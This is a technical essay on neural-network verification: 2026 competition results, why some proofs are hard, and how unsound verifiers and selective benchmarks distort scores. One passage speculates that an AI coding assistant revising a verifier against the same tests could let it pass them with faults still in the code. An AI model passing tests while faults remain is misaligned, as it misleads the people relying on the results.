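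No tool verified the spacecraft-docking benchmark for its full initial set. The craft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target along each of two axes and must stay below a speed limit that rises with distance. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear speed limit, but the initial set leaves very little margin below that limit. At the closest starting point the limit is about 0.403 metres per second, and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% therefore fails immediately. JuliaReach completed a proof in about seven seconds when the range of starting velocities was halved, which roughly halves the highest starting speed.

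Verification of VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, shows roughly how fast an aircraft can be descending at the start and still stay safe. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends towards it. The safety property requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and refute it for 22.5. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, they prove it for 22.5 and refute it for 25.5. The original property requires safety for every sequence of choices, but these runs cover only two fixed strategies.

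A proven stable region would be the closest counterpart to a network-wide bound, since the guarantee holds for every state in the region with no time limit. The LSNC-ReLU results don't give the region's size, and the level c has no obvious unit, as with a radius in latent variables.

Figures for tolerated sensor noise are harder to find. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks adds noise to the controller's readings. The closest any of them comes is a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration of a simulated car. The POMDP analysis discussed earlier computes a limit, but that limit applies to a sensor's error probabilities and uses expected reward as the criterion.

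Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that controllers trained on sets can be verified for large perturbations, while controllers trained on adversarial examples improve only against the attack used in training. The navigation results support the claim that set-based training makes verification easier, but they don't show that the controller tolerates more noise, because the tools checked both controllers on the same initial set with exact readings.

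A search for the noise limit could use the same halving procedure as a search for a pointwise radius, with a complete closed-loop proof at each noise level. The set-based navigation controller would be a good first case. CORA verifies it in 2.3 seconds with exact readings, so ten noise levels would take under half a minute if the time per proof stayed the same. That time would probably rise, because noise widens the controller's input at each of the 30 steps. For a certificate, each noisy sensor would add an input to the merged network. With six state variables and six noisy sensors, halving every input range once would produce 4,096 boxes, compared with 64 for exact readings.

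## What limits verification as networks and inputs grow

The 2026 competition allows a rough test of the common explanation that proofs fail because the network is too large, since α,β-CROWN attempted every benchmark set and the networks range from 275 parameters to 138 million. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues. "Settled" is the share of questions for which α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample. "Proved" is the share it proved after excluding questions with a counterexample. "Proved" is the better measure of verification because an attack can find a counterexample without computing any bounds.

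| Set | Free inputs | Parameters | What can vary | Settled | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000–67 million | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | the whole state space | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | aircraft state, latent variables | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | flight state | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000–68 million | distance, latent variables | 95% | 89% |
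| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | a ring of states | 100% | 100% |
| Distribution shift | probably 8 | 342,000–855,000 | latent variables | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | rewordings of a sentence | 100% | 100% |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | inputs to database and video software | 100% | 100% |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | demand on a power grid | 99% | 98% |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | pixels, radius not given | 84% | 47% |
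| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | pixels, radius not given | 80% | 76% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | pixels, by 1/255 | 62% | 62% |
| Certified training | 3,072 or more | not given | pixels, by 1/255 to 8/255 | 63% | 55% |
| Malware | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | not given | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | pixel ranges from a camera movement | 99% | 99% |
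| YOLO | 8,112 | not given | pixels, size not given | 92% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 or 12,288 | 3.6 million | pixels, radius not given | 89% | 86% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | pixels, by 1 to 15 steps | 80% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 1–150,528 | 138 million | one pixel to all pixels | 100% | 100% |

Some of the published figures conflict. Ladner and colleagues' overview gives the YOLO set 1 to 308 inputs and up to 37 million parameters, almost the same figures as for NN4Sys. This is probably a copying error, because the detector takes a 52-by-52 colour image, which requires far more than 308 inputs. For TinyImageNet, the overview gives 9,408 inputs, but the description implies 12,288. Cropping the images from 64 to 56 pixels a side would explain the difference. The overview also lists seven sets in the extended track that the results list in the main one.

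Parameter count is a poor predictor of whether verification succeeds. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the much larger VGG-16 but only 62% of those about transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Of the 209 questions it left open in the main track, 205 come from seven of the sets in which image pixels vary: CORA, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO, the transformers, the traffic signs and the certified-training set, which uses networks trained with proven bounds. Those seven sets contain only 28% of the questions. Pixels also vary in VGG-16 and MetaRoom, but α,β-CROWN left only one question open across the two.

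This comparison can't be used to rank the causes of failure, because the proposers chose how hard each set would be. They removed easy images from the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer 18 of the 60 certified-training questions in a run of 1,000 seconds. But the table does show that large networks are not always hard to verify.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They put a small front section before an ordinary network. For each input x, it computes t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b), which equals t whenever x is between a and b. If the permitted disturbance keeps x in that range, the rest of the network, whatever its size, receives a constant. Four of the five verifiers proved all five examples robust in an average of four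 to six seconds, and the fifth didn't support the network's structure.

A proof usually becomes infeasible because it needs too many steps. Each step also takes more computation in a larger network, because calculating a bound means passing through the whole network.

### Why some small networks are hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The first of the proof's two parts shows that a correct guess of which ReLUs are on and which are off is easy to check, because it leaves only a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

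The second part translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The result is 0 if x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, and 1 otherwise, because only that combination makes the clause false. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so each variable needs a second ReLU to exclude them. For x between 0 and 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1.

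The verifier then has to determine whether any input makes every clause equal 1 and every one of these second expressions equal 0. Such an input solves the formula, and a proof that none exists shows that the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows a method that is. (The competition's SAT ReLU set uses an encoding of this kind.)

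These networks need only one hidden layer, so verification can be hard even for shallow networks. But the construction needs a separate input for each variable, so it doesn't show whether verification is hard for large networks with only two or three inputs.

### Unstable neurons

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases a verifier must check. If it checked a million cases per second and could discard none, 30 unstable neurons would take 18 minutes, 40 would take 13 days, and 50 would take 36 years.

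In practice, verifiers discard most cases early, and fixing one neuron as on or off often determines the state of others. If one neuron is on only when a₁ exceeds a₂ and another only when a₂ exceeds a₁, the second must be off whenever the first is on. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that looks during the search for neurons that become stable, meaning fixed on or off, in this way. Earlier methods exploited stability by retraining or modifying the network, so their proofs didn't apply to the original network.

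To isolate the effect of instability, Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built ReluSplitter, which adds unstable neurons to a network without changing its output. In their example, a ReLU receives the sum x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is always between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on. ReluSplitter replaces it with three units:

- p = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
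- q = max(0, 3.5 − x₁ − x₂)
- output = max(0, p − q + 4.5)

Since p − q always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, the output is the same as before. But p and q can each be on or off, which raises the number of unstable neurons in the small example network from two to four and the number of on/off combinations from 4 to 16. Because p and q are never on together, only about half of the 16 can occur, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately may not rule out the rest.

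On fully connected MNIST networks, the rewriting made verification more than five times slower on average. On two sets of convolutional and residual networks, questions that had taken less than two minutes to solve were still unsolved after 20 minutes once the networks were rewritten. Instability may not account for all of the slowdown, because each rewritten layer also adds another layer to the network, along with units that pass the unchanged values through it.

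The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter questions, a mix of originals and rewritten versions with three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, NeuralSAT settled 108, and SuperSimple, which doesn't split, settled 52. The best tools can therefore handle moderate added instability, at least on networks that were already manageable.

### Free inputs

TLLVerifyBench tests verifiers on networks that are large but have few inputs. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, built it from "two-level lattice" networks. These compute a set of linear functions, take the smallest value in each of several groups, and output the largest of those minima. Each network has two inputs and one output. The verifier must prove that the output stays on one side of a threshold whenever both inputs are between −2 and 2.

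Five tools settled all 32 questions, with 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples, in about ten minutes or less per question. One of the five was SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound by design. The network has 67 million parameters, but that count overstates the difficulty because many of the weights are zero. They are zero because Ferlez stacked separate computation paths into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it. Even so, NNV proved only eight properties and n2v none, so having few inputs doesn't guarantee success for every method.

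Much of the advantage of having few inputs is that fewer combinations of on and off ReLUs can occur. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A layer of 300 ReLUs gives 300 lines, which cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, each with its own combination. With five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion. With 300 or more, all 2³⁰⁰ combinations can occur, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Later layers divide the pieces further, but a network with few inputs and n ReLUs still has far fewer than 2ⁿ combinations.

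Troxell and colleagues found the same interaction in their experiments. They estimated how many inputs influence the correct class's lead by dividing the square of the summed absolute gradients by the sum of the squared gradients. For a digit image, the result is 1 if a single pixel matters and 784 if all pixels matter equally. When this estimate was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Seven of the 30 questions in Oval21, a set of small convolutional networks, had estimates above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers proved any given one of those seven.

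### From a small radius to all inputs

A single unit shows how free inputs and the disturbance radius combine. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with half the weights equal to 0.05 and half equal to -0.05, and that the sum for a given image is 2.

| What can vary | Range of the sum | State |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, by 0.01 | 1.61 to 2.39 | always on |
| All pixels, by 0.06 | −0.35 to 4.35 | unstable |
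| Ten pixels, by 0.06 | 1.97 to 2.03 | always on |
| All pixels, from 0 to 1 | −19.6 to 19.6 | unstable |

A larger radius also widens the input ranges of later layers, so more units become unstable and the relaxation of each becomes looser. The larger region is closer to a real counterexample, so the proof needs tighter bounds. These effects explain why proof times can rise steeply with the radius, as they did for ACAS Xu.

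How a network is trained affects how hard it is to verify at a given radius. For the certified CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on about 1.3% of images at 8/255, compared with 7% to 14% at 2/255. This is partly because the networks trained for the larger radius classify fewer images correctly, which leaves fewer to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that networks trained to have fewer unstable neurons remain easy to verify as the radius grows, while those trained with the comparison methods do not.

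The last row of the table corresponds to a network-wide bound. The problem for Φ_m contains two copies of the network, and in both, almost every unit that depends on many pixels becomes unstable. The number of free inputs also doubles, from 784 to 1,568 for an MNIST network.

However, the leading tools settled every instance in Cersyve and TLLVerifyBench, two benchmark sets with questions about the whole input space. The networks in these sets have at most six inputs, which suggests that network-wide bounds will be realistic for controllers with a few sensors long before they are for networks that process camera images.

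### Operations other than ReLU

Sigmoids and trigonometric functions, like attention, stay curved no matter how often the verifier splits them, but this alone doesn't prevent a proof. The networks in the ml4acopf set predict settings for an electricity grid, and the set's formulas contain sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions in the set, while PyRAT settled 40, so handling these functions well still takes specialised work.

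Curved operations seem to cause the most trouble when many inputs can vary. The cGAN set includes vision transformers, but only five inputs vary, compared with 3,072 pixel values in the transformer set. α,β-CROWN settled a much larger share of the cGAN set. This isn't a controlled comparison, because cGAN also includes convolutional networks and the published totals don't separate the two types.

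Some failures occur simply because the tool does not support the type of network. In tests by Troxell and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 properties of two kinds of attention network. PyRAT supported only one of the two kinds, and Marabou and nnenum supported neither.

### Bounding neurons one at a time

Enclosing each unstable ReLU separately loses the connections between units, so even for plain ReLU networks, these bounds have a limit that faster computers can't overcome. Salman, Yang and colleagues measured the loss in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) by computing the best possible bounds of this type for MNIST and CIFAR networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The results were not much better than those of existing fast methods, and a large gap remained between the disturbances that the bounds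 could certify and those at which attacks succeeded.

A construction by Troxell and colleagues shows where the gap comes from. Two ReLUs receive the same sum s with different constants added, for example h₁ = max(0, s + 0.2) and h₂ = max(0, s − 0.2). Since h₁ receives the larger value, h₁ − h₂ is never negative. But if s lies between −1 and 1, enclosing each ReLU separately allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.32 at s = −0.2. The best lower bound on h₁ − h₂ is then −0.32.

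Suppose the correct class leads by 0.1 plus the average difference over 100 such pairs, each with its own s. The lead is always at least 0.1, but the computed lower limit is −0.22. Splitting h₂ in one pair corrects the limit for that pair, but in the less favourable case this raises the average by only 0.0032. Some branches therefore need 69 splits, and the full search needs more than 20 trillion cases.

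Troxell and colleagues tested 46 convolutional networks built on this principle, allowing ten minutes for each. The two best verifiers proved 36 of them. Loose bounds can also cause timeouts even when the on/off behaviour is simple. In another of their constructions, the correct class's lead barely changed within the region, but verifiers slowed down or timed out as the gap between the true lead and its interval bound grew.

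### What GPUs and cuts have gained

GPUs let verifiers examine far more cases per second. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, β-CROWN processed about 4,000 times as many branches per second as the older method with a linear-programming solver. That is a large gain in practice, but if every unstable neuron doubled the work, the verifier could handle only about 12 more of them in the same time. The extra threads in the 2017 MNIST experiment had the same limitation.

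Cutting planes can reduce the number of cases instead. In the example with 100 pairs, adding the constraint h₁ ≥ h₂ for each pair gives the correct limit of 0.1 without any splitting. On the CIFAR-10 network, cuts reduced the number of branches about 80-fold. But in real networks the related pairs aren't known in advance, so the verifier has to find useful cuts itself.

Discarding input regions already proved safe also helps, as α,β-CROWN has done since 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers say this more than halved the running time on Lyapunov stability problems.

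The eight highest-ranked tools in 2026 all ran on machines with GPUs. Troxell and colleagues instead ran their tests on a server with 32 processor cores. Given six minutes per question, Marabou settled 20 of the 30 Oval21 questions, NeuralSAT 18 and α,β-CROWN 15. Configuration may explain some of α,β-CROWN's weaker result, since competition teams can tune their tools for each benchmark, but its usual lead clearly depends partly on its hardware.

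*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) put the limit for constraint solvers at about 100,000 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN has since proved properties of VGG-16, which has more than 13 million ReLUs, over 100 times that limit. However, most of the VGG-16 proofs probably allowed only a few pixels to vary.

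## How far the published results can be trusted

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, and most verifiers return only "unsat". A method that is sound in theory can still produce a false proof if its arithmetic is inexact or its code has a bug.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the 32-bit format common on GPUs, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. A verifier adds up thousands of products per layer, so rounding errors can build up. These errors are usually tiny, but some proofs hold only by a tiny margin. If the true lower limit on the correct class's lead is −0.0000001 and the computed one is 0.0000001, the verifier reports an invalid proof.

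Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up prevents floating-point errors from making the bounds invalid. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on a CPU. PyRAT used a GPU machine in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its results. The α,β-CROWN team offer 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and make no such claim in their competition entry.

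Most proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but a car or robot runs it with rounded numbers. If the top class's proven lead in score is smaller than the rounding error, the deployed network could still output another class.

### Hidden counterexamples

The competition usually exposes a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe a case where this failed. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question in the vision-transformer set, and no participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. (ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the same set in 2026 fit this pattern.)

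Zhou and colleagues therefore built a set of networks with planted counterexamples. (The first author is Xingjian Zhou, not the Duo Zhou of the work on cutting planes.) They start from random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels. For half of these inputs, they pick a counterexample in advance by moving every number up or down by 98% to 100% of the permitted radius. This puts it near one corner of the permitted region, which has about 34 million corners when there are 25 inputs. They then train the network towards two goals at once:

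- It should misclassify the planted point, but only just. Training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
- It should correctly classify the points that an attack finds elsewhere in the region, including those from the last 300 rounds of training.

With no limit on how far the wrong class could lead the correct one, on average no more than 1.2 of ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden. None stayed hidden when training used only the latest attack.

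In the two networks they measured, the misclassified area around a planted counterexample was very small: the nearest correctly classified point was on average less than 0.001 away, while the permitted radius was 0.2 or 0.5. They then attacked each region from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, ran a second suite of attacks, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither found. Another 260 properties have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

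Three verifiers reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten when splitting units, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its average. Both tools use auto_LiRPA, a code library for bound propagation. The library computed wrong bounds, without warning, when neighbouring patches didn't sit exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed the fault. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, 19 on transformers and ten on a network with tanh units. The cause is still unknown.

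PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs. On the average-pooling networks, this is little evidence that they are reliable, because neither tool proved anything, even for inputs without a planted counterexample.

The pooling fault also shows why agreement between tools can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same false answers because they shared the faulty code. SuperSimple builds on the same library.

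Zhou and colleagues also tested the benchmark by inserting faults into verifiers and running them on four convolutional networks. When they shrank every range a verifier computed, the first false proof appeared only at a shrinkage of between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the tool. When they made the verifier discard subproblems at random, the first false proof appeared only once it discarded 38% to 45% of them. They take this as evidence that the benchmark works, but it also means that the benchmark can miss smaller faults. A slightly faulty verifier probably still can't finish these proofs within the 100-second limit, so it times out and its fault goes undetected.

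ACT's developers test the bounds more directly, by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values it produces lie within them. This could catch a fault like the one in average pooling before it leads to a false proof.

### Logic formulas with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU set from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Manino converted each formula into a network in which any solution to the formula is a counterexample to the property being checked. The correct answer to every question is therefore known, even if no tool can find it.

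α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple was credited with 31 proofs and 34 counterexamples and received 14 penalties. The 31 proofs are suspicious, because in exact arithmetic its method shouldn't be able to prove any of these properties.

The reason is the encoding described in the previous section, which is consistent with the number of hidden units in the set. If every variable is ½, every clause counts as satisfied. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is supposed to exclude such fractions, since it equals ½ there and a counterexample requires 0. But bound propagation uses a straight line as the upper bound of the ReLU, and for x between 0 and 1 that line is x itself. The lower bound of the expression is then x − x = 0, which doesn't exclude a counterexample. Without splitting, SuperSimple should return "unknown" every time.

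A rounding error that lifts the limit just above zero, or code that accepts a limit of exactly zero, would produce a "proof" whether or not the formula has a solution. Either could explain both the 31 correct proofs and the 14 penalties, but this is an inference. Ladner and colleagues give no cause, and some of the penalties could be for invalid counterexamples.

### What counted as wrong in 2026

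Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance. A property can hold up to a radius of 0.1 and fail at 0.10001, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie within the limits exactly. They then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software:

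- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets the penalty for a wrong answer.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise a claimed proof.
- If it misses by more, the tool that submitted it gets the penalty.

Two tools can therefore give opposite answers about the same property and both earn full points. On a new adaptive cruise control set, α,β-CROWN reported 34 of the 50 properties as proven and gave counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proven. None of the three received a penalty, probably because the disputed outputs fell within the tolerance.

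Ladner and colleagues count these incorrect answers in the main track, including counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 sets, with 661 in safeNLP | a late bug spoiled its counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench | none |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | none |
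| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | none |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in ACAS Xu | none |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | none, but its proofs are unsound by design |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | none |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | none |

The counts are little help in estimating how often a tool reports false proofs, because a faulty counterexample receives the same penalty as a false proof. In safeNLP, 662 of the 1,080 properties are false. NeuralSAT found valid counterexamples to 573 of them and received 86 penalties. The totals don't show whether it found real violations and reported them incorrectly or claimed to have proved false properties. The penalties did affect the ranking, since NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth if it had left all 94 questions undecided.

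The counts can also miss false proofs. In 2026 a tool that falsely proved a property was penalised only if another tool found a valid counterexample. The organisers didn't score tools against the known answers in sets such as SAT ReLU, though they plan to explore this.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in both tracks of the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

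In the main track, the verifier settled 3,108 questions and received no penalties. Readers have to trust its code to accept its 1,947 proofs, but not its 1,161 counterexamples, because the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network.

The sets with known or planted answers provide the best evidence about those proofs. On SAT ReLU, Vibecheck answered all 100 questions correctly. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, it reported 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples and left seven questions open. PyRAT, CORA, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN also reported 14 proofs each. Vibecheck's record is good, and better than that of several tools written without such an assistant.

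But both sets use only simple ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. They don't test how Vibecheck handles attention, for example, so its 111 proofs on the transformer set have much weaker support. The pooling fault in auto_LiRPA, which two leading verifiers shared, affected only one type of layer. PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v also received no penalties, so Vibecheck's clean record doesn't distinguish it from them.

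The competition platform also returned result files to the tool authors, who could use them to fix mistakes that the benchmark questions exposed, while other mistakes remained. This applies to every entrant, but an assistant that can quickly revise code against the same tests may make it easier to pass them with faults still in the code.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Users wouldn't need to trust a verifier's code if the verifier supplied a proof that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

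In one case of the example from the section on computing bounds, a₁ was at least a₂ and the correct class led by a₁ − a₂ + 0.3. A counterexample in that case would need both a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ − a₂ + 0.3 ≤ 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 0.3 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record how to combine the inequalities, not how it found that combination. The checker repeats the subtraction with exact fractions, checks every other case the same way, and confirms that the cases cover the whole region.

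The main drawback is that the proof grows with the search. On the CIFAR-10 network in that section, β-CROWN averaged 208,018 branches per question. If every branch needed 1,000 numbers of eight bytes each, one proof would take about 1.7 gigabytes. The real figure could be lower because only the final cases need a certificate, but exact fractions can take more space and are slower to compute with. Methods that need fewer branches, such as those with good cuts, would give shorter proofs if the checker can confirm the cuts.

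Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to a particular base verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. Even a checked proof wouldn't help if the property file specified the wrong property, or if rounding changed the deployed network's output.

### Why a high score doesn't mean a robust network

Even if every answer is right, a benchmark score mostly measures the verifier's performance rather than the networks' robustness. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored 100 on safeNLP because they settled every question, although 61% of the answers were counterexamples.

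The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets also leave out images that basic bound propagation could verify. The α,β-CROWN team kept some images with known counterexamples in the CIFAR-100 set to help expose unsound tools, and these make up about 18% of its questions. The transformer set leaves out such images.

Two invented networks, each tested on 1,000 images, show what removing both kinds of image does:

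| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by a basic method, so removed | 600 | 100 |
| Known counterexample, so removed | 200 | 700 |
| Left in the benchmark | 200 | 200 |
| Proved by the leading tool | 120 | 120 |
| Share of the benchmark proved | 60% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy on all 1,000 images | 72% | 22% |

The benchmark result is the same, although network A is certified on more than three times as many images.

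The certified-training benchmark contains a larger share of hard questions than the full set it was drawn from. Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. It settled 95% of the 60,000 questions and timed out on the other 5%. He then chose ten questions per network by how long they had taken, including three that had timed out, so timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark. In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the benchmark questions.

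Proposers of other benchmark sets also adjust the difficulty. For the power-grid networks in ml4acopf, they changed the size of the disturbance and the permitted violation depending on whether a simple attack succeeded. Readers therefore can't use the share of cases proved in that set to estimate how often a power-grid network is safe in normal use.

### Tuning and tracking progress

The scores also depend on how experts configure the tools. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 participants chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. Participants therefore couldn't tune their tools to the exact questions, but they could still tune them to a known family of networks. NNV's developers adapt their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT's developers can select different modes for different sets. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, so its results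 may be closer to what a new user would get on an unfamiliar network.

Participants also propose many of the benchmark sets. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 main track. Those seven account for about half of the tool's lead over PyRAT in total score. But its lead over Vibecheck would be slightly larger without them, so they don't explain its first place.

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either. Each set gives the best tool that year 100 points and scales the others in proportion, so a tool can improve and still lose points if a rival improves more. One unsound tool can also distort the scale. On the transformer set, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored 61.5 because ACT reported 200. If ACT's result were withdrawn, those 123 proofs would score 100.

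For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues propose scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year, along with less tuning and stricter tests of soundness. A fixed set of questions would show whether tools settle more of them over time, but developers could gradually tune their tools to it. Drawing new questions from the same source each year would reduce that risk, provided the selection rule didn't depend on what the current best verifier can solve. The organisers have also published their evaluation platform, so other researchers can rerun the tools on their own machines.
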